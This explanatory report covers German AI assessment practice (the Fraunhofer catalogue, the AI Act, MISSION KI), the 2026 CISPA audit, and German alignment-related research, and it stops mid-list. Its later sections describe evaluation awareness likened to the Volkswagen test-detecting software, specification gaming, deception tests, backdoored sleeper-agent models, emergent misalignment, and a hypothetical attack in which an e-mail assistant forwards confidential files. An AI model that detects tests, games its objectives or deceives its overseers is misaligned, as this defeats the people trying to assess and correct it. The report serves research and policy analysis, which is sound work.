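A hospital that buys software for reading brain scans can't easily tell how well it works. The maker's figures may come from convenient test data, and few hospitals have staff who could repeat the tests. Buyers of lifts, who have a similar problem, rely on an outside inspector with a checklist. Germany has had a detailed checklist for AI since July 2021, when Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute near Bonn, published its AI assessment catalogue. The EU's AI Act will make some inspections compulsory, but not before December 2027. Most makers of systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act will inspect their own products.

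(A certificate in this sense is an inspector's written judgement, unlike the mathematical guarantees that researchers calculate for classifiers.)

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The catalogue is written for developers who want to document their work and for assessors who want to check it. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, its English edition, divide the risks into six dimensions:

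| Dimension | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Recruitment software favours men without good reason |
| Autonomy and control | The software does too much on its own, or users don't know enough to intervene |
| Transparency | Nobody can explain or reproduce a result |
| Reliability | The model gives wrong answers, on ordinary inputs or on slightly disturbed ones |
| Safety and security | A malfunction injures someone, or an attacker manipulates the system |
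| Data protection | Personal data or trade secrets leak out |

The assessor examines a whole application, meaning the model and the ordinary software around it. For a car's pedestrian detector, this includes the program that checks the detector's output for consistency, but not the route planner. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each dimension, rate the damage that a fault could cause as low, medium or high. Assessors can skip a dimension rated low, except reliability, which can't be rated low. If wrong answers did no harm, a random number generator could do the job.
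2. List the risks in each remaining dimension and state how much risk is acceptable.
3. Turn these statements into criteria that someone can check, with numerical targets where possible.
4. Document the measures taken against each risk, in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation.
5. Compare the results with the criteria and record every gap.
6. Weigh the gaps across all dimensions and reach an overall judgement.

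The catalogue lists many possible measures and metrics but sets no minimum values, because any fixed value would be too strict for some applications and too lax for others. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation, which developers often score from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. A German standards roadmap recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for doctors' letters.

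The developer proposes the targets and has to justify them, so the assessment depends heavily on how critically the assessor reads that justification. An assessor can work from the developer's own test reports, but Poretschkin and colleagues note that independent tests give more assurance. An assessor may also accept a shortfall in one dimension if closing it would do more harm in another. For example, publishing more about a model makes it more transparent but can also help attackers.

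### A brain scan classifier, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Here is how the reliability dimension might apply to it, using invented figures.

A missed bleed can kill a patient, so the rating is high. The company states that the software is for adults and four scanner models. It sets targets and tests the software on 1,000 scans that it didn't use in training, 200 of which show bleeding.

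| Criterion | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found | at least 95% | 192 of 200 (96%) | yes |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged | at most 10% | 64 of 800 (8%) | yes |
| Bleeds in the test data from each scanner model | at least 30 | 80, 60, 40 and 20 | not for the fourth |
| Bleeds found when the scans are noisy | at least 90% | 170 of 200 (85%) | no |

The assessor finds the worst fault by checking the third criterion. On the fourth scanner, the software found only 15 of 20 bleeds, while on the other three it found 177 of 180. The overall rate of 96% hid this difference. With only 200 bleeds, a measured 96% is also compatible with a true rate from about 92% to 98%, so the assessor should ask whether the 95% target applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of that range.

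Even the count of missed bleeds depends on who labelled the scans. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance* (2023) describes a real network for the same task and a Fraunhofer tool for finding its weaknesses. Three radiologists had labelled scans by majority vote, and the analysis showed that inconsistent labels hurt the network's performance. If one of the three radiologists had also seen no bleeding in most of the eight scans where the invented software missed a bleed, the assessor might judge these misses less harshly.

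The company could collect more scans from the fourth scanner and retrain the model. Or it could remove that scanner from the list of permitted ones and add a program that sends very noisy scans straight to the radiologist. The second option is quicker and would satisfy the criteria, because the software would no longer have to process the scans it handles badly. This is legitimate, but it makes the description of the permitted use as important as the verdict, since a hospital that owns the fourth scanner would gain nothing from the certificate.

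The company also has to plan for changes after the sale, for example by checking a sample of scans whenever a hospital buys new equipment. It has to search for hidden weaknesses too, and the catalogue recommends heatmaps, among other methods, for this. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognised ships by the waves around them, much like the one that recognised horses by a photographer's tag. The ship classifier's developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves.

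### Pilots, projects and standards

The catalogue is published, so anyone can read and criticise it, but there is much less public evidence about what happened when companies used it. The foreword to the English edition mentions successful "initial pilot assessments", and Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* refers to numerous successful pilot projects. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany and says many companies already use it. These are the institute's own claims, and they leave out details such as how many systems failed and which faults the assessors found.

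*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but also cumbersome, because developers who want to check only their data have to look through all six dimensions.

The follow-up, Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), is a flagship project of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia's AI programme. According to Fraunhofer IAIS (2024), which leads it, the partners are developing criteria that make tests comparable, along with demonstrations and prototype testing tools. The project also includes a working group with the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. In a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, Poretschkin says the method starts by specifying exactly where a system will be used and describing the possible inputs in meaningful terms. For the brain scan software, these might be the scanner model,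 the patient's age and the size of the bleed. A program can then search for combinations on which the software does badly, and might identify the fourth scanner even if nobody had suspected it.

MISSION KI, a project of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, produced a finished standard. The project ran from May 2023 to December 2025 with €32 million in funding, according to VDE (2025), an association of electrical engineers that took part. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the standard and an online testing portal in November 2025. The standard is voluntary and covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, particularly those of small companies that want to show customers or public buyers some evidence of quality.

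OECD's *MISSION KI*, a catalogue entry by the standard's makers, describes how the standard works. The standard draws on the Fraunhofer catalogue, criteria from the BSI and an earlier VDE specification. A company first rates how much protection its application needs in each of six areas, which resemble Fraunhofer's dimensions. It then grades itself from A to D on many individual points, and these grades determine the result for each criterion. Where the need for protection is high, the result must be an A. An outside check is optional.

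A pass means the documented measures look appropriate for the application. The standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk, so two systems with the same grades could fail at quite different rates. VDE offers evaluations under the standard as a service (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

Five of the TÜV inspection companies (SÜD, Rheinland, Nord, Hessen and Thüringen) founded TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in October 2023. *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a partner profile on the website of the European project EUSAiR, says the venture is developing measurable criteria and test methods for AI and helping to write standards. Within EUSAiR, it contributes to operational requirements and compliance standards. These are aims and assignments, not published methods that outsiders could try on a system. TÜV AI.Lab already runs the AI Act Risk Navigator with TÜV SÜD, a free website that helps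 companies find out which risk class their system belongs to but doesn't test the system.

### Who needs an outside inspector?

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements, only for systems it classes as high-risk. The maker carries out some assessments, and a "notified body", an independent organisation appointed by a government, carries out the others. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) worked out which rule applies to which system. They work at DAkkS, the authority that accredits Germany's testing organisations, but wrote in their own names.

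| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Medical device, machine, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, if product law already requires an outside body | The outside body, which also checks the AI Act's requirements |
| The same kinds of product, if product law doesn't require an outside body | Nobody under the AI Act, unless the system is on the list of sensitive uses |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies the official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
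| Other listed uses, such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | The maker |
| Safety components of vehicles | Nobody yet under the AI Act; changes to vehicle law are to settle this later |

An outside body would have to check the brain scan software because it is a medical device and lives depend on it. A program that ranks job applicants can also do serious harm, but its maker may declare that it meets the requirements without an outside check. Systems on the list of sensitive uses can also be exempt from the high-risk class if they only do a minor task, such as tidying up work a person has already finished.

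Jacobs and colleagues criticise the first two rows of the table. Whether an AI system in a product counts as high-risk depends on how dangerous lawmakers considered that product, often before it contained any AI. Adding a learning component can make a formerly harmless product dangerous, and lawmakers acknowledge in the AI Act's preamble that product laws don't cover such risks. The EU's machinery regulation partly addresses this by requiring an outside body to assess machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. But custom-made medical devices mostly need no outside assessment, even if errors in their software could be fatal.

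They also object to what the outside body examines. Under the AI Act's own procedures, the assessment includes the maker's quality management, including how it monitors a product after the sale. Several of the older product procedures don't require this. That may be acceptable for a lift cable, but an AI system's performance can deteriorate when its surroundings change, even if the software stays the same.

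A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Jacobs and colleagues completed their analysis while the Omnibus was still a proposal, so details for individual product groups may have changed.

The official standards are also late. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows that the quality management standard, EN 18286, was still a draft in February. The delay matters most for face recognition, where a maker can avoid the notified body by applying the standards, but only once they are finished.

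Germany probably has no notified bodies for the AI Act yet. TÜV SÜD has written that the procedures for appointing them are still under way. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, still listed workable appointment procedures among the company's lobbying aims. That suggests the appointment system wasn't running by the summer, though Germany could have appointed a body since. Companies can already buy voluntary attestations, but these don't replace an assessment by a notified body.

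### One version, one use

A certificate applies to the system the assessor tested, for the use the maker described. Under the MISSION KI standard, a result expires if the system's purpose or surroundings change, or if the maker significantly alters the software. The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

This suits the brain scan software, which has one task and may stay the same for a year, but not a general-purpose language model. Such a model may summarise doctors' letters and also write code, so nobody can describe its permitted inputs the way the company described its four scanners. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't involve notified bodies.

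Developers also change these models often, sometimes under the same name. If a website had obtained a certificate for a hate speech filter based on GPT-4, an update could have halved the filter's detection rate, as in the comparison by Evertz and colleagues, and the website would still have held the certificate.

The testers' main reply is that they assess applications rather than models. A hospital's letter-writing assistant, for example, has a fixed use even if its model can do other things, and the hospital can insist on a fixed version. This argument is convincing for narrow applications if the supplier keeps the old version available. It is less convincing for an assistant that reads e-mail, browses the web and runs programs, because such an assistant can receive almost as wide a range of inputs as the model itself.

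Testers can also examine how a company develops and operates its AI systems. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, the Lamarr Institute, an AI research centre in which Fraunhofer IAIS is a partner, distinguishes this process test from a product test, which checks what one application does. Process tests assume that good processes lead to good products. A process certificate can remain valid through many updates, for example if the company reruns the same 1,000 test scans before each one. But it gives less information about any particular version, and a careful company can still release a bad model.

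Another limit of the Fraunhofer catalogue for modern assistants is that Poretschkin and colleagues normally assume an application contains a single AI component. Assessors can examine several components separately, but the catalogue doesn't cover how they interact. An e-mail assistant protected by a detector and an LLM judge has three AI components, and the contests on prompt injection showed that an attack has to get past all of them together.

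### Would the tests notice deception?

None of the catalogue's 19 risk areas is devoted to systems that deceive their users or testers, or to evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The closest match to loss of control is a risk area on dividing tasks between people and software, which covers "inappropriate autonomy". It deals with how much a developer should let the software do alone, rather than with software that gets around its limits. The MISSION KI standard has criteria for human supervision but no separate criterion for deception, evaluation awareness or loss of control.

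The omission is understandable, since the catalogue dates from 2021 and a network that detects bleeding cannot deceive anyone in the relevant sense. Poretschkin and colleagues state that their list of risks is incomplete and that developers and assessors must add any others they identify. Assessors of a language model could therefore add deception, but they would have to devise their own criteria and tests.

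Evaluation awareness is the harder problem because it affects all the other results. The procedure relies on systems behaving in use much as they do in tests. That assumption failed with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emission limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The catalogue requires real-world tests and monitoring during operation, which offer some protection because an assessor could compare a system's everyday records with its test results. But this works only for faults that show up in the records, and a false report to a user may look just like a true one.

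### The inspectors' own interests

The TÜV companies would earn money from mandatory tests, and they lobby on the rules. TÜV-Verband's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), an entry by the companies' trade association in the lobbying register, calls for the highest possible level of protection, especially for high-risk systems in fields such as medicine and transport. TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) states that it assesses the Omnibus from the testing bodies' point of view. TÜV SÜD already sells attestations for the AI Act. DAkkS also has a stake, though a smaller one, because more outside testing would mean more testers to accredit.

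The people who say the available tests already work also sell those tests, which is a reason to be careful with their claims. Their commercial interest doesn't make the case for testing wrong, because the argument that a maker shouldn't be the only judge of its own recruitment software is equally good whoever puts it forward.

Critics of the AI Act cited by Jacobs and colleagues object more to the fact that the maker of a system hires and pays the private body that assesses it. A body that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient one. To guard against this, the law requires notified bodies to be independent and competent, which they preferably show through accreditation by a public authority such as DAkkS, which continues to monitor them. This supervision makes open favouritism risky, but it is less effective against lenient targets, because the Fraunhofer catalogue allows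 targets to be set case by case as long as they are justified. If testing bodies published how many systems failed, and against which targets, outsiders could at least see whether one body is more lenient than another.

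## What did the 2026 investigation of CISPA find?

Outside auditors who inspected CISPA in 2026 concluded that the centre had protected its data and secrets inadequately, but they could neither confirm nor rule out that security-relevant knowledge had left the centre. The federal research ministry classified their report, so the public knows its contents mainly from what the minister, Dorothee Bär, told a parliamentary committee.

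### From the first warnings to the audit

In August 2026, Green members of parliament sent the government a list of questions titled *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026). In it, they infer from an earlier ministry answer that security agencies had told the ministry of continuing concerns about CISPA in 2023.

In summer 2024, CISPA's supervisory board and owners, the federal government and Saarland, asked the centre for a research-security strategy, a plan to keep sensitive knowledge from people who might misuse it. Security agencies warned again in autumn 2025. Both dates come from Head Topics' *Forschungssicherheit*, a repost of an article in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, which had obtained a later ministry answer. Handelsblatt also heard that there was no majority on the supervisory board for fixing the problems.

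CISPA presented its strategy on 10 June 2026, almost two years after the request. Eight days earlier, the ministry had publicly raised the prospect of the extra €45 million a year for the centre's growth. The Greens object that the ministry attached no conditions on research security.

On 18 June, Handelsblatt reported on CISPA's cooperation with Chinese institutions, some of them close to the military. In response, CISPA's owners ordered a special audit on 22 June, released the founding director, Michael Backes, from his duties until it was finished, and paused all research projects with Chinese partners, Rhein-Zeitung reported. A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG carried out the audit, and from late July the team also looked for breaches of compliance and governance rules.

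KPMG's report of about 400 pages was ready by 22 September, and Bär informed the research committee the next day. On 24 September, the owners announced that Backes and CISPA had parted by mutual agreement because they had different ideas about the centre's future. The owners also thanked him for building it up. The audit has cost the federal government €1,714,544.18 so far, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026).

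Rhein-Zeitung's report of Backes's departure names no successor. An older version of CISPA's *Data privacy policy* lists Backes and Kevin Streit, the chief operating officer, as the two managing directors, so Streit may be running the centre until the owners appoint a new scientific director.

### The findings

The table sets out the main questions and the auditors' answers, as Bär presented them and Rhein-Zeitung reported them.

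| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did CISPA protect its data and business secrets adequately? | No |
| Did the management do enough about export control, secrecy and research security? | No |
| Did CISPA work with people or institutions from China that posed a risk? | Yes, it cooperated and published with them |
| Could security-relevant knowledge have flowed out? | Yes, at any time, given the ways into the research network |
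| Did it flow out? | Neither confirmed nor excluded |

Bär said that, figuratively speaking, the centre's doors had stood wide open. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so only records of who opened or transferred files could show that somebody took a copy. The auditors said they couldn't draw a reliable conclusion from the data available at CISPA. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that nobody copied files, though the opportunity to do so doesn't show that anyone did.

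The audit was also supposed to establish whether anyone had broken the law. The findings that Bär made public concern the centre's organisation and management. They include no allegation that any individual researcher passed on secrets or that any particular research paper was harmful.

### What Backes and CISPA say

Backes rejected the charge that CISPA had done too little to protect itself. According to taz's *Helmholtz-Zentrum im Saarland*, he wrote in June that Germany had long lacked a clear consensus on how to deal with China and that political guidance was often contradictory. He said his centre had always been cautious, reviewing the scientific content of planned work, checking people's details against public information and relying on the visa process. He supported his own suspension and welcomed the audit.

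CISPA said in June that it checked its projects and partnerships against legal and other requirements and had appointed a research security officer. It also cited the new strategy, which the supervisory board had adopted at a regular meeting before the newspaper report appeared.

Backes had said that he received no support, while the ministry later answered that it knew of no request from CISPA to the security agencies for help in checking foreign staff or partners. Both statements could be true, in which case the agencies and the centre each seem to have waited for the other, although the agencies had been warning the ministry for years.

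### Which AI research was affected?

The pause applied to all projects with Chinese partners, including any AI projects among them, and only to those. The owners' announcement, as Rhein-Zeitung reported it, named no AI projects, and the paper's September reports on the results don't mention whether the paused projects have resumed.

Handelsblatt described one of the research groups it was concerned about as working on IT security, privacy and AI, and another as working on machine learning and privacy. Marc Henrichmann, a conservative (CDU) politician who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, spoke of published findings on vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems and disinformation. He said that if researchers connected to China's military were involved in such work, it would be a security matter of the highest priority, according to osna.fm's *German Politicians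 Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*.

Asar and colleagues asked whether anyone had checked sensitive joint papers against export and sanctions law before publication. Their examples were papers on manipulating AI models, flaws in firmware (the software built into devices), and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a program or model misbehave). Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked about source code, models and training data in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft*, a similar list of questions from the right-wing AfD. Neither list of questions shows that such material left the centre.

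None of the published findings concerns the studies of misuse that Backes co-wrote.

### Origin and risk

Handelsblatt reported that 18 of the 19 members of one group were of Chinese origin, and that another group was entirely Chinese. It also noted that a 2017 law obliges Chinese citizens to cooperate with their country's intelligence services when required. The security argument is that even researchers who mean no harm could come under pressure, perhaps through relatives in China.

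This is a reason to protect sensitive files, but a headcount is poor evidence that something went wrong. The law applies to citizens, and a person "of Chinese origin" may well be a German citizen. Nor can anyone tell from a person's origin what they had access to or did with it. China trains a large share of the world's machine learning researchers, so a centre that recruits internationally will employ many of them. Still, 18 out of 19 is unusual, and the Greens reasonably asked how the group had selected its members.

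A researcher's ties to particular institutions are more informative than their origin. A current contract with a laboratory that works for the military, or a scholarship that demands loyalty to a government, creates an obligation that a centre can check. The auditors referred to people and institutions that posed a risk, but their criteria aren't public, so we can't tell from that wording how much such ties mattered at CISPA.

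*CISPA-Skandal* (2026), a commentary on the affair, recommends giving access to sensitive data only to those who need it for their task, recording that access, and withdrawing it when they change projects. Such rules provide much of the protection without requiring anyone to judge people. They would also help against a German employee who sells secrets or a criminal who steals a password, and would have left better records for the auditors.

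### A secret report

Members of parliament may read the KPMG report only in the Bundestag's secure reading room. When the research committee discussed it on 7 October, members were not allowed to tell outsiders what they had heard. Ayse Asar of the Greens called the classification of the entire report incomprehensible, according to taz's *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*. Sonja Lemke of the Left party said the government's handling of the affair was damaging CISPA, scientists' trust in politics and the freedom of research.

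Bär said that a legal review had left no choice but to classify the report. The ministry also withheld most of its answers to 57 later questions from the Greens, citing the welfare of the state. A report on weaknesses in a research network could help someone break into it, which justifies some secrecy but doesn't explain why the ministry can't publish a version without the technical details. The conservative opposition in Saarland's parliament asked for such a version, and its leader, Stephan Toscani, says that the governing party refused.

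Asar's strongest objection is that the ministry decides who may read the report and also provides the only public account of it. The ministry represents CISPA's majority owner and had known of the security concerns for years, so its own supervision also needs explaining. Bär's summary may be accurate, but the public can't check whether it leaves out criticism of the ministry.

### Tighter rules

The owners are now reorganising CISPA. Bär's ministry will again fill the federal seat on the supervisory board itself. The research journalist Markus Weißkopf, cited in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026), sees power moving from the centre's management to its owners, and thus to politicians.

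Other institutes will probably feel the effects too. *Politiker fordern Sicherheitschecks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026) reported that politicians from three parties want checks on research security throughout Germany. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China* (2026) describes two papers from within the governing coalition. In one, conservative specialists call for a law that makes federal funding depend on protecting sensitive knowledge. They also want stricter visa rules, and they want research organisations to adopt binding rules by the end of the year for cooperation with countries outside the EU. In the other, the Social Democrats propose a list of sensitive technologies.

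An unpublished ten-point plan for research security is also circulating. The journalist Jan Martin Wiarda calls it an attack on the autonomy of research institutions and says it conflicts with the May 2025 recommendations of the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the government. Alicia Hennig, a China specialist whom Henschel and colleagues also quote, by contrast finds academics slow to face geopolitical risks because they still take open science for granted.

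### Should researchers publish attacks on AI?

Most researchers who find a way to attack an AI system publish it, so that developers can build defences and outsiders can test them. But a paper detailed enough to help a developer stop an attack can also help someone carry it out. This is dual use, a term for goods and knowledge that serve both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes.

After leaving CISPA, Backes argued that exchanging information is the main purpose of a scientific partnership and not a fault or an offence. This is a good defence of joint papers but a weaker answer to the audit, which criticised how CISPA protected information it had not chosen to share. Anyone can already download a published paper, so the material at risk is what the researchers haven't published, such as source code, a partner company's secrets, or security flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

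Suppose a group discovers in March how to make a popular e-mail assistant forward confidential files. It tells the developer, which fixes the flaw in August, and the paper comes out in September. Anyone who copied the draft from the group's network in April would have had a working attack for four months. By September, the paper would mainly help readers understand how such flaws arise. Better security on the group's network would therefore make open publication safer without requiring the researchers to publish less.

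This works only if somebody can repair the fault, as developers can with the image-scaling attack. It doesn't work for jailbreaks of models with public weights, and it only partly works for indirect prompt injection. But attackers could easily have found prompt injection themselves, and if researchers had kept quiet, companies would have connected assistants to e-mail without knowing the risk. In such cases, researchers can publish the principle and the success rates but give the most effective prompts only to people who build defences, though fewer outsiders can then check the result.

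A research partner who helps develop an attack also learns more than the finished paper contains, such as which settings matter and which approaches failed, and may see results months before the public does. But a German centre that stopped working with Chinese researchers would also lose access to their knowledge.

Existing law gives only limited guidance. The EU's dual-use regulation requires licences for exporting certain goods, software and technical knowledge, but it largely exempts basic research and information that is already public. A German list of sensitive technologies could fill part of the gap, depending on its wording. An entry for "attacks on AI systems" would cover most of the field, including the programs developers use to test their own models. An entry for unrepaired flaws in products people are using would be much narrower and would cover the material that an open network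 exposes most.

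## How closely does this research engage with alignment?

Most German research on trustworthy AI deals with alignment only where the two fields share a problem, such as jailbreaks. A few groups, mostly outside the security centres, work explicitly on alignment.

Names are a poor guide because two teams can run nearly the same experiment and call it "robustness" in one paper and "alignment" in the other. Four questions about a group are more useful. Does it study what a model does when nobody is attacking it? Do alignment researchers use its methods? Does it take part in policy on loss of control (situations in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system)? And who funds it?

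### Failures without an attacker

The Berlin researchers who developed heatmaps have come close to alignment research without using its vocabulary. Their pinball network scored by nudging the table and ignored the flippers. Alignment researchers call this specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In Darmstadt, Schramowski and colleagues found that an image generator produced nudity that the prompts hadn't asked for. Neither failure involved an attacker. The Munich group, by contrast, uses the word "alignment" in its titles but mainly studies models under attack, as CISPA does in its work on prompt injection and model theft.

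In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff at the University of Stuttgart tested whether language models can deceive. He gave them short stories, for example about a burglar looking for a valuable object. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer almost every time in the simple stories, while older models showed no such ability. A model would need the same ability to give its user a false report, but the result doesn't show a tendency to lie to users, since most people would also mislead a burglar.

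At the University of Bonn, Florian Mai and Lucie Flek work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their 2025 paper with colleagues, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compares four methods a company could use to prevent this when customers fine-tune its model. One is to mix some harmless examples into the customer's data.

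Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research works on the problem behind the pinball case. Most learning agents try to make some score as high as possible, and he designs agents that aim for a target range instead. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent orders coffee for an office that needs about 100 cups a day. A small order makes 60 cups and a large one 160. An agent that maximises coffee always places the large order. An agent that aims for 100 cups on average places it with probability $p$, where

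$$60\,(1-p) + 160\,p = 100, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4.$$

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver gave an algorithm for keeping several quantities, such as cups, cost and waste, within a chosen range over many steps. It guarantees that the expected totals fall in that range, provided that the range is reachable. Many courses of action usually meet the target, so the agent can pick a cautious one. The guarantee requires a complete description of a finite world in which no situation ever recurs, and nobody has such a description for a language model that browses the web.

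CISPA researchers came nearest to this kind of work when they studied negotiation. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), Abdelnabi, Schönherr, Fritz and colleagues had language models play the parties to a negotiation. Each party had secret scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum score below which it should refuse a deal. GPT-3.5 mostly failed at the task, and GPT-4 did better but still fell short. The researchers also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, and examined how this affected the group. Because the researchers assigned these goals, the study can't show whether a model would acquire such goals in training.

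### Alignment in the ELSA agenda

CISPA also coordinated ELSA, the European network for safe and secure AI, whose funding ran from September 2022 to August 2026. Engel (2025) reported in *15 research institutions and universities join "ELSA"* that the network grew from 26 members to 41. CISPA's Mario Fritz co-edited the network's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), which is organised around three "grand challenges": robustness and safety, learning from many people's data without exposing it, and human agency and oversight.

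In a chapter on language models, the editors write that the larger debate about alignment and AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) also deserves attention, then turn to "the imminent risks of the current technology". The technical problem they stress most is that models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. The chapter's opening list of problems uses "alignment" to mean agreement with ethical principles and human rights, which is closer to compliance than to the question of what goals a model has learned.

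The editors are more specific about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard alignment method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. They doubt how far it can protect against attacks, since companies seemed to be fixing jailbreaks one at a time. They cite a theoretical argument that no such training can rule out every undesired behaviour, and evidence that some behaviour of RLHF models gets worse with scale. They focus on whether an attacker can undo the training. An alignment researcher would also want to know what a model learns from the ratings when nobody interferes, for example whether it learns to flatter its raters.

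The chapter on oversight comes closer to loss of control, with a demand that machines "remain our servants and not our masters". The difficulties it lists include opaque models, speed, scale, and the many organisations that contribute to one system, but not models that work around their overseers. The proposed response is mostly research on law and regulation, and the network's members acknowledge how little is known here. They say it is unproven that technical standards lead to meaningful oversight, and report the criticism that private bodies write those standards without democratic control.

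One of the agenda's examples, listed under robotics and human oversight, is an alignment problem, though the agenda doesn't call it one. A user tells a kitchen robot to fetch an object from a shelf and put it on the table, on the side where the user normally sits. The robot has to work out what the user wants, keep its distance from people and move slowly near them. A robot that took the shortest route and knocked someone over would still have followed the instruction as given.

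### Shared methods

Alignment researchers can use security methods to find out whether a bad behaviour is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues later proposed using this kind of secret trigger to test attacks. The Munich group's search programs could also look for such triggers.

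ELSA's editors, in turn, drew on interpretability research when they suggested detecting prompt injection by looking for unusual patterns in the predictions a model forms layer by layer. A year later, Abdelnabi and colleagues also examined the model's internals with TaskTracker, though in its present form it can't detect drift from the task unless a document caused it.

These are similarities and citations, which are weaker evidence of engagement than alignment researchers running German code on their own problems. The link between the Darmstadt moral direction and the later work on refusal is also of this weaker kind. But the people involved do meet, and Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026) lists Konrad Rieck, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute in Bochum, and Jonas Geiping as speakers at a press briefing in May. Geiping's group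 in Tübingen has "safety- and efficiency-aligned learning" in its name.

### Policy and money

ELSA's members later addressed loss of control more directly than in their agenda. ELSA's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a slide presentation, lists a panel on the subject at an EU AI Office workshop on best practices for evaluating systemic risks. The office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A talk for the office was also about what AI developers had failed to learn from cybersecurity. Members worked with SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses AI risks, on an "uplift study" of AI and cyber risk, which estimates how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. The slides don't give the study's results or the panel speakers' positions.

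CISPA's other policy links are mainly about security. *CISPA Agrees on Cooperation with Munich Security Conference* (Klöckner, 2026) announced an agreement to strengthen the exchange between researchers and security policymakers. Fritz's published statements on ELSA's extension and enlargement praise the network's research and its value for Europe but do not mention alignment. Antonio Krüger of DFKI commented on a report prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In a release distributed by idw, he called for more investment in safety technology and said that Germany and Europe shouldn't rely on regulation alone to contain risks.

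Public money pays for most of this research. The EU funded ELSA as one of nine "networks of excellence" (Engel, 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*). ELSA in turn gave twelve small companies €60,000 each. CISPA gets only a small part of its budget from companies. Alignment research in Britain and the United States has depended much more on private philanthropy and AI companies.

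German researchers are therefore less exposed to pressure from those companies, but they have good reason to describe their work in the EU's terms. This probably explains part of their preference for "trustworthy" over "aligned". The work itself often begins with an attacker, which has more to do with the researchers' training in computer security.

The slides list several projects and proposals to follow ELSA. ELLIOT is an EU project on large models that handle several kinds of data. ELLE, an application to the EU's Marie Curie programme, was still under negotiation. Another EU application was under review, and a proposal to the German research ministry was in preparation. The titles given don't mention alignment or control, though a project's title is weak evidence of what its researchers will do.

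### Did the models learn anything by surprise?

Iryna Gurevych's group at TU Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi at the University of Bath were sceptical about loss of control. Their argument is about emergent abilities, skills that appear in large models but not in smaller ones, without anyone training the model for them. If harmless skills can appear this way, dangerous ones might too.

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*. A prompt might contain three film reviews, each labelled "good" or "bad", and a fourth without a label. A model trained only to continue text will often add the right label, because it can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to AIwire's *Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity’s Future?* (2024),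 the team tested 20 models from four families on 22 tasks in two settings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, mostly fails at complex tasks when someone simply asks it to do them.
2. If the model is large enough, it can do many of these tasks once the prompt contains examples.
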